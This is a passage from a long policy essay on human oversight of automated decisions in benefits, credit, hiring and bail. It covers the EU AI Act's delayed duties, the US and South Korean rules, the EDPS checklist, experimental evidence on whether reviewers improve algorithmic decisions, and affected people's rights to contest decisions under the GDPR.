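The delays led the EU to postpone the duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to its recitals, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected.

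The wording of Articles 14 and 26 has not changed, but they now apply later, and for systems already in use the delay may be much longer than the new dates suggest. If a city installs a benefits tool in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the duties apply to the city only from 2 August 2030, the final date for systems intended for public authorities. For a bank that installs a credit-scoring tool on the same day, there is no final date. Under the recitals, the provider could also keep selling unchanged copies of that tool after the deadline without bringing them under the new rules. An organisation that wants to avoid the oversight duties therefore has a reason to buy early and avoid significant design changes, even if they would improve the system.

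The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 and covers the staff of all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. The old version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they could. Under the final wording, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They must take account of those people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the systems. A new sentence adds that this "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy in any individual.

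White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* still describes the goal as a "sufficient level", but the published text has dropped that phrase. The rest of the new article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, to recommend common objectives.

The softening of Article 4 matters less for reviewers than it first appears, because Article 26(2) still requires anyone who oversees a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training. General AI literacy was always a weak substitute for that. The act's definition, which Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page quotes, concerns informed use of AI and awareness of its opportunities and risks, and a caseworker can have both and still miss the sister's loan. But Article 26(2) does not apply until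 December 2027, so until then the softened Article 4 is the AI Act's only training duty for people who review benefit or hiring decisions.

The Omnibus made two smaller changes. First, a deployer can now copy or refer to parts of its data-protection assessment in its Article 27 assessment. This avoids duplicate work but may encourage the narrow focus on privacy that FRA found among providers and deployers of benefits systems. Second, the Commission's future guidelines must now cover Article 26 as well as the provider's duties. The guidelines are probably the best opportunity to define "necessary" training and support, although the Omnibus sets no deadline for the part on Article 26.

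### The American and South Korean versions

The United States applies the same design to its own government. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds federal agencies but not private banks or employers. AI is "high-impact" if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. It is debatable, for example, whether a fraud score is a "principal basis" when an official weighs it against four other documents.

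Above the line, an agency has seven minimum practices to follow. It must:

- test the system before using it
- assess its impact
- monitor it
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- offer remedies or appeals
- consult users and the public.

The US memorandum requires recurring, product-specific training, which is firmer than the AI Act's "necessary" training. Oversight has to suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable, but the memorandum does not set a number of reviewers. People should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

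The seven minimum practices do not include notifying the affected person. Someone who is refused a federal benefit can often still appeal, because the refusal letter explains how, but may not know to argue that software misread a record. An agency, which already judges what it needs, can also exempt itself from a minimum practice if its chief AI officer finds in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

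South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to private companies. It treats AI as high-impact if it is used in a listed area, such as health care, hiring, loan screening or public services, and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. A business that develops AI or offers products built on it must consider in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm whether it does. This helps a little with the problem of self-classification, since a company that is honestly unsure doesn't have to guess.

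The business must then manage risks, protect users, prepare explanations as far as is technically feasible, keep documents and have people manage and supervise the system. The act doesn't specify how many people are needed or how they should be trained. It requires advance notice to "users", whom it distinguishes from "affected persons". If a bank buys a loan-screening tool, the bank may be the user who gets the notice, while the applicant is an affected person. The act also states as a principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, where technically and reasonably possible, but an applicant who doesn't know about the tool is unlikely to ask for one.

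### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a much more concrete account of good oversight, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a tool for those institutions to assess themselves, not a test of legal compliance, and leaving boxes empty does not in itself break any rule.

The checklist goes well beyond Article 14 on who reviews decisions. It recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision that has legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. It also recommends recording how often the overseers disagree, and settling disagreements with a tie-breaker and, if necessary, a decision by senior management.

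One person needs 1,670 hours a year to read 10,000 proposed withdrawals, and a second independent reviewer would double that. If the two disagreed on 6% of files and each tie-break took 20 minutes, the office would need another 200 hours, bringing the total to slightly more than two full-time employees. Whether the city should pay for a second reviewer depends on how many errors that person would catch that the first had missed.

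The checklist requires initial training on the system, including exercises based on known failures and material on automation bias. The institution periodically has operators decide cases without the system, which should show whether they still can. It also reconsiders its oversight procedure whenever it updates the system, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. Top managers also take a course, which seems sensible after Robodebt, where the people who set the targets weakened oversight at least as much as the people who met them.

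Several items protect the reviewer's attention and independence:

- a maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during oversight work
- rest periods after high-stakes or upsetting decisions
- the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- planted errors, where these can't hurt anyone, with a record of how many the operator catches and how quickly
- audits of a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable ones.

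The planted errors are the most valuable of these because they let the institution measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes, which it otherwise can't do. In the earlier example, the city couldn't know that its reviewer caught 40% of wrongful withdrawals. It could estimate that rate with enough realistic planted cases, although reviewers may be more alert if they know a test is under way.

The checklist covers affected people in less detail. It includes accessible appeals and a way to feed people's comments back into the system, but has no item on telling them that the system exists. Its plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning are for the staff who use the system.

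If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also advises the institution not to put it into production until it has fixed the problem. This limits what "commensurate" measures can justify, since an organisation can't make an unreliable benefits tool acceptable just by hiring more people to correct it.

The checklist is compatible with a single threshold, but its second reviewer amounts to another tier for decisions with especially serious effects. Tailoring does not rule out a few fixed minimums of that kind. The binding regimes have adopted very few of them:

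| | Who reviews | What affected people are told | How reviewers are trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027 for listed uses) | Competent people with authority and support; the number is up to the organisation, except for two separate verifiers of remote biometric matches, with exceptions for policing and migration | That they are subject to the system, with special rules for law enforcement | "Necessary" training, with no fixed content or length |
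| US memorandum M-25-21 (federal agencies) | Human oversight that suits the use; no set number | Human review and appeal where appropriate; notice is not a separate minimum practice | Recurring and specific to the system |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | People who manage and supervise the system; no set number | Advance notice goes to users; affected people should be able to get an explanation where feasible | Not set out in the act |
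| EDPS checklist (voluntary, EU institutions) | More than one independent overseer for decisions with legal effects or high impact | Accessible appeals; no item on notice | Compulsory course, exercises on known failures, automation bias, periodic tests without the system |

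## The case for proving that oversight works before relying on it

A deployer can meet every duty described so far by appointing competent reviewers, training them and giving them an override button, yet not know whether they improve its decisions. To find out, it would need to know how many wrong outputs they catch and how many good ones they make worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that an agency should have evidence that people can oversee a system before it counts their oversight as a safeguard.

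### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does, and others, such as Canada's directive, require that officials keep their discretion. In his view, they share the unexamined assumption that people can oversee these algorithms.

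Experiments suggest that people often can't oversee AI systems effectively. A reviewer has to judge, case by case, when the system is wrong, and usually doesn't learn whether an override was right.

Green thinks this creates a further problem, because officials and courts that believe a reviewer will catch the errors may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a man challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, partly because they had other information and were free to disagree with the tool, but it required a written warning about the tool's limits. The ruling therefore relies on judges to give the score its proper weight, an ability that the experiments put in doubt.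 Green also discusses Detroit, where the police defended face recognition by pointing to the people who check its matches.

A reviewer can also end up taking the blame for a system's errors. EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest employee absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. A caseworker with six minutes per file may have had no real chance of finding an error, but the vendor and the managers who set the pace can still blame the caseworker, whose name is on the decision.

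### What an agency would have to prove

Green wants governments to move from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if it gets approval.

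For example, a city that wanted software to propose benefit withdrawals would have to justify using a prediction in that decision. It might then run a trial in which its own caseworkers reviewed past files with known answers. If the caseworkers missed most of the wrong proposals, the city could not launch the system and list them as a safeguard. It would have to redesign the review and test it again, look for a better system, or carry on without one.

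This is a much heavier burden than Canada's expert review, whose advice a department can decline. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece published in The Parliament Magazine before the act was adopted, proposed something similar for Europe. It called for randomised controlled trials of oversight as part of the conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and argued that nobody should deploy a system in a form whose biases reviewers could not prevent. The act as adopted does not require such trials.

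The best objection to Green's proposal is that it tests human oversight of AI but not the decisions caseworkers make without AI. Few welfare offices have measured how often caseworkers working without software wrongly refuse someone. If such refusals are common, they will continue during a year spent collecting evidence about an AI system. A fair trial would therefore have to include caseworkers deciding alone, and an AI system with imperfect oversight might still perform better than they do.

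Public approval also has a weakness, because benefit claimants are a minority in most cities, and voters who never expect to claim may care more about the savings than the errors. Green's evidence requirement helps, because councillors would at least have to approve a known error rate in public, but they could still approve it.

### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

A stronger version of the argument holds that reviewing individual cases does harm when the system is better at the task than the reviewer. The arithmetic behind the benefit-withdrawal example, put in general form, shows why this is likely. Let *p* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. For yes-or-no decisions, the reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if:

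*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *w*, or equivalently *c* ÷ *w* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The reviewer therefore has to be more selective as the system improves:

| Accuracy of the system | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to override a wrong output than a right one | Highest tolerable rate of wrongful overrides if the reviewer catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 17.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
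| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

If a missed error does more harm than a wrongful override, the required ratio falls in proportion. For example, if a missed error is five times as harmful, a reviewer of a 95% accurate system needs a ratio of 3.8 instead of 19.

The formula does not include how accurate the reviewer would be alone. A reviewer who would get only 80% of cases right can still improve a system that gets 95% right, provided they override it only when they know something decisive, such as the real source of a claimant's "income". So the stronger version can't be true of every reviewer, and whether it is true of most has to be settled by evidence.

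The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares them using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

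| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the human | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in case review. One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when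 to trust themselves, but they did not test that explanation.

The relevant row of the table depends on the choice an organisation faces. If the law forbids it to automate a decision fully, its realistic alternative to a human with AI is a human alone, and the +0.64 is encouraging. But to find out whether its reviewers protect people from a system's mistakes, it has to compare the combination with the system alone. A welfare office could truthfully report that AI has made its caseworkers more accurate, even if their changes make the AI's proposals worse.

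Results varied greatly between the experiments behind these averages, and many participants were students or paid online workers. The studies also scored only what the researchers chose to measure, so they can't be used to judge whether a person was right to show mercy, for example. They also predate current models. Better models probably make a reviewer's job harder, because they move more tasks into the bottom rows of the first table, unless the remaining errors are easy for people to spot.

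### More willing to use the system, and less accurate

Some of the pressure to keep a person involved comes from users, who like to be able to change the result. Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured both this preference and its downside in *Putting a human in the loop*. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and estimates from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the chosen estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

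Participants who could not adjust the model's estimate chose the model 66% of the time. Letting people adjust it raised this share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. It also made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

The loss is tiny, and a designer might accept it to get people to use a good system. The pattern of the adjustments is more worrying, because reviewers are supposed to be most useful when the system is badly wrong. Participants changed 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those furthest from the truth, and they made smaller changes to the worst estimates when they did adjust them.

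But the participants saw only the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, had no special knowledge of American schools, and got no feedback. The experiment is good evidence against asking an untrained person to second-guess a model from the same data, but much weaker evidence about a caseworker who can telephone the claimant.

The increase in uptake supports Green's worry about legitimacy. People trusted the arrangement more because they could intervene, even though their interventions did not improve it. Most of them still said that a human should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions.

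### A bail trial in which the judge did better than the tool

Bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, provide a counterexample to the stronger version. At a first hearing, a judge either releases the arrested person on a promise to return or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool, calculates scores from the person's age and nine factors about their criminal history, and a fixed formula converts the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial in which the judge saw the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

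Courts can't simply count a judge's mistakes, because researchers can see whether the police rearrest someone the judge releases, but not what someone required to post bail would have done after an unconditional release. Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the tool gets round part of this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people. Without the tool, the judge releases 560 people who stay out of trouble, but with it, only 540. Since the groups should contain about the same number of harmless people, researchers can conclude that the tool caused about 20 more unnecessary bail orders without knowing who received them.

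In the real trial, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. The judge still disagreed with the recommendation in more than a quarter of cases.

The tool did not decide alone for any group of defendants, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had, given the outcomes they could observe. They found that the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge, and that it was not clearly better at avoiding releases that led to a new arrest. The judge was the better choice if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release, and the data did not clearly favour the tool at any weighting they tried.

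They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and included more unnecessary bail. This is weak evidence about current models, since Llama 3 is old and was given only the risk tool's few inputs, without the rest of the file or the hearing.

The trial shows that requiring proof can weaken the case for the tool instead of the case for the reviewer. Removing the judge would have made decisions worse, but the tool did not improve the judge's decisions, so a county that applied Green's test would have had trouble justifying using the tool. The results are interim and come from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method.

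These results also differ from those of Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The two studies cover different courts and tools, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. A county that had read only one of the studies could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about its own judges, which is a good argument for gathering local evidence.

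### Do professionals correct a discriminatory system?

Oversight is partly for accuracy, but under the AI Act it should also protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether it does in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

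Members of the public first acted as applicants by doing sums or deciding how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, earning more if the chosen applicant performed well. One group had no AI. A second got recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

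The warning did not make people more careful. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, though they did not follow either very closely. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. The fair model removed that preference, while the discriminatory model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality, partly because Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

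The experiment does not show that people are incapable of correcting discrimination, because that was not the participants' task. They earned money by picking strong performers, and most would have earned more by following either model completely. But real recruiters are often in a similar position. In interviews after the experiment, 13 participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

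### The reply that oversight works under the right conditions

Defenders of oversight can answer that much of this evidence comes from people whom nobody had equipped to succeed. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a reviewer would need. They start from the aim of reducing risk and derive four conditions:

- Causal power means that the reviewer can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does a workplace that ignores what the reviewer does.
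- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. The reviewer doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. A person may lack it because of exhaustion, or because watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions mean that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

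Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, which gives an answer to the problem of blame. A caseworker who had no time to read the file, or no way of learning that the data was wrong, was not morally responsible for missing the error, even if their name is on the decision. Responsibility lies with whoever had the power and knowledge to arrange the work differently.

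The conditions help explain the experiments' results. Sele and Chugunova's participants could change any estimate but had no information that the model lacked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew about the discrimination but had a financial reason to accept it. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict, in which a hiring manager must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness. Making someone else responsible for guarding against unfairness might help more than another warning about bias.

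Some fixes can backfire. Making reviewers account for their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they have to file a report after each override, they may let a doubtful output pass to avoid the paperwork.

The interface can also make a reviewer's knowledge less useful. RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia, predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff see the system's assessment first and then press a button to confirm or modify it, so they never record a judgement of their own. They agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that staff should have disagreed more often, since a prisoner with an 18% risk may still be much more dangerous than average. To protect independent thinking, Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could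 make up their own minds before they see the system's output.

Another approach is to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen minimum probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. In some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer. It would not help the claimant with the sister's loan if the system's only answer were that the money was income, because no person would review the file.

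Feedback may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025, latest version August 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical study gave participants one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Compared with the better of human and AI alone, the average effect of combining them was −0.17 without this feedback and +0.12 with it. When people also got explanations of the AI's outputs, the gap was wider, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it.

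So the pessimistic average may partly reflect experiments that gave people no chance to learn. But the estimates are uncertain, and because no study assigned feedback at random, the studies with and without it also differed in other ways. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Feedback is also hard to provide in a benefits office. A caseworker can learn that a withdrawal was wrong if the claimant wins an appeal, but if the claimant gives up, the file gives no sign of the mistake and the decision appears correct.

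The four conditions have a limitation as a reply to Green. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague, because different jobs need different amounts, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This makes the conditions adaptable, but it also lets people explain any failure of oversight afterwards by saying that the reviewer must have lacked sufficient knowledge. An organisation can use the conditions to design a reviewer's job, but it still has to measure what the reviewer does to find out whether it has succeeded.

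### How an organisation could test its oversight

A checklist is the easiest test to run, and an employer that has done nothing will fail it, but a reviewer who misses most errors can still pass. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests checking whether someone has told the reviewer about the tendency to trust AI too much. A tick for that item may be weak evidence of effective oversight, since a warning about discrimination did not make the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment more careful.

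In an experiment, reviewers would supervise the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the reviewers detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and replaced bad decisions with correct ones. The organisation could also compare designs, for instance by giving half the reviewers one kind of explanation and half another. Such experiments fit the EDPS definition of effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

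Good experiments need more cases than one might expect. If a city's reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a usual 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 planted errors, the margin falls to about 7 points. The city also needs to measure how often the reviewer overturns correct proposals. If that happens in 10 out of 200 cases, the rate is 5%, give or take 3 points. For a system that is 95% accurate, a reviewer with a 40% catch rate would reduce the total number of mistakes if they overturned 2% of correct proposals, but increase it if they overturned 8%. A test with plenty of planted errors but few correct cases could therefore fail to measure the more important rate precisely.

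In their paper on testing, Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that small organisations may lack the money or research expertise for experiments, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test after the system or staff change. They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. It would make sense to require the experiment from the start where a wrong decision could deprive someone of their home or liberty, because a checklist is least likely to reveal the failures that matter most in those cases. Providers that sell the same system to many cities could share the cost, although each city would still have to check that its own caseworkers had as much time and authority as the reviewers in the shared test.

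For some risks, there is no agreed correct answer. A system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so researchers who plant "unfair" outputs must first decide what counts as unfair. Langer, Lazar and Baum also worry that organisations will justify their arrangements after the fact, since almost any design can look like the best possible without a concrete standard. An organisation can avoid this by publishing, before the test begins, its definition of an error and the catch rate it considers acceptable.

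## The case for putting the affected person first

Reviewers often miss errors because nothing in the file looks wrong, but the affected person may see the error at once. A claimant whose payments stop because of a loan from her sister knows where the money came from, may have a bank transfer to prove it, and has a strong reason to complain. People who put the affected person first therefore start by telling her about the decision, explaining it and letting her contest it, and treat internal review as a backup.

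Putting the affected person first would mean that reviewers spend most of their time on disputed decisions. They would need training in hearing claimants, checking new evidence and writing reasons. A more serious impact would call for an earlier hearing. Someone who loses a small supplement could object afterwards, while someone who depends on a benefit for rent should be able to respond before the money stops.

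Few people who hold this view want to abolish other safeguards. American proposals for regulating AI have focused on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for adding an individual right to contest decisions. This right would be modelled on due process, the principle that people should get fair procedures when someone with power over them makes an important decision.

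### How appeals change the arithmetic

Appeals also direct reviewers to the files most likely to contain mistakes. Suppose the city whose system proposes 10,000 benefit withdrawals a year, 500 of them wrong, carries them all out, explains each one and lets people appeal. If 30% of the people wrongly cut off appeal and 5% of the others do (these numbers are also invented), the city gets 625 appeals. Of these, 150, or 24%, concern a wrong decision, compared with 5% of all files.

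A reviewer who reads every file reduces the number of mistakes only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong proposal as a right one. For a reviewer who hears only appeals, that threshold falls to about 3.2 times. If the claimants' evidence allowed this second reviewer to correct 80% of the wrong decisions they hear while overturning 5% of the right ones, they would be 16 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and so would reduce the number of mistakes.

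| | No review | One reviewer reads every file | One reviewer hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files to read | 0 | 10,000 | 625 |
| Wrongful withdrawals that stand | 500 | 300 | 380 |
| Wrongful overrides | 0 | 475 | 24 |
| All mistakes | 500 | 775 | 404 |

Appeals produce far fewer mistakes for much less work, but they leave 80 more people wrongly without their benefit. Reading every file would do less harm overall if a wrongful withdrawal is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a wrongful override, which it may well be for a household that lives on the money. The 120 people who win their appeals also go without payments until they win. If only 10% of the people wrongly cut off appeal, the city corrects 40 withdrawals and leaves 460 in place, so the number of people left wrongly without their benefit depends heavily on how easy it is to appeal.

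### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as a principle of AI ethics and asked for comments. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the replies, from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. The replies described contesting a decision as a sequence of steps. People have to learn that a decision has been made and that they can challenge it, get enough explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and have a clear way to ask for a review. Somebody must then carry out the review and tell them the result.

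The replies said little about what the explanation should contain, but administrative law gives a better idea. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the Australian system, where people with a right to appeal can ask for a statement of reasons that sets out the important findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. It's also good practice there to warn someone of a likely adverse decision and let them respond before it is made. For the benefits claimant, the warning could be a letter saying that the office has counted a €2,000 transfer as income and will stop her payments in three weeks unless she can show it was something else.

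Without such details, a right to appeal may be of little use. Houston's school district ended some teachers' contracts based partly on a statistical model's scores, and the company that designed the model would not release its source code or methods. As Lyons and colleagues recount, twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had too little information to challenge the decisions meaningfully.

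Legislators also have to decide how much of the process to specify in advance. Kaminski and Urban place systems of contestation on two scales, one running from precise rules to open standards and the other from mostly providing a procedure to also establishing substantive rights. The American law on credit-card billing is near the precise end of the first scale. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge. The card company then has to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but does not describe the procedure.

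A benefits office could adopt the American rule and keep paying until it has decided the appeal. This would protect people whose benefits it had wrongly decided to stop, but it would also encourage some people who no longer qualify to appeal just to get a few more months of payments.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that organisations should make contestation a requirement at every stage of a system's life. This is partly because people may lack the information they need to use a right to human intervention, and partly because the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. A benefits system built on this principle might record which transactions led to each proposal and let staff rerun a case with corrected data. An office that bought a system without those functions could struggle to answer an appeal.

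### What EU law obliges an organisation to say

The rights that come closest to this view are in the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they do not invoke it. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

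| Provision | When it applies | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | When it collects someone's data, from them or from elsewhere, for such a decision | Tell them about the automated decision-making, the logic involved and the likely consequences |
| GDPR Article 15 | When someone asks about their own data | Provide a copy of the data and, for such decisions, the same information as above |
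| GDPR Article 22 | When an exception permits such a decision | Let the person bring in a human, give their view and contest the decision |
| AI Act Article 26(7) | Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace | Tell the affected workers and their representatives |
| AI Act Article 26(11) | When a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people | Tell those people that they are subject to it |
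| AI Act Article 86 | When someone believes that a decision based on such a system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | Explain, on request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it excludes systems for critical infrastructure. EU or national law can add other exceptions, and the article does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

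The GDPR's strongest rights apply only when no human makes the decision. An organisation that adds a conscientious reviewer may therefore owe the affected person less information than one that automates everything. Scholars have long disputed whether the right to information in Article 15 also covers other automated decisions (Metikoš, 2023). Article 86 of the AI Act reduces the problem because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. But Article 26 does not apply to the listed uses until December 2027, so for now people depend mainly on the GDPR.

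The SCHUFA ruling made it harder for organisations to avoid those rights by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about her data. It gave her the score and a rough account of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The bank could not have given her the details either, since banks generally don't have them.

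The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The agency must therefore comply with Article 22 and explain the logic of the score. The ruling concerns a company that supplies scores to others, so it does not settle whether Article 22 applies when a city's own system scores a claimant and its own caseworker signs the letter. Still, a city whose caseworkers almost never depart from the score should not assume that their signatures take the decision outside Article 22.

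In a second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information about the logic involved" must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

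The ruling requires an organisation to explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

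An organisation that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. This compromise is sensible for the affected person, who usually needs to know what the system got wrong about them and has little use for the whole model.

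The Austrian case also shows how persistent people may have to be to contest a decision. The woman won in Austria's Federal Administrative Court in October 2019. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce the court's decision, saying the agency had told her enough, and she had to go to court again. The European ruling came more than five years after her first victory, and the Austrian court still had to apply it.

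### When human involvement is only symbolic

Uber argued that people, not software, had decided to remove several drivers it suspected of fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, software looked for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated an account. An Amsterdam court accepted in March 2021 that this counted as human involvement.

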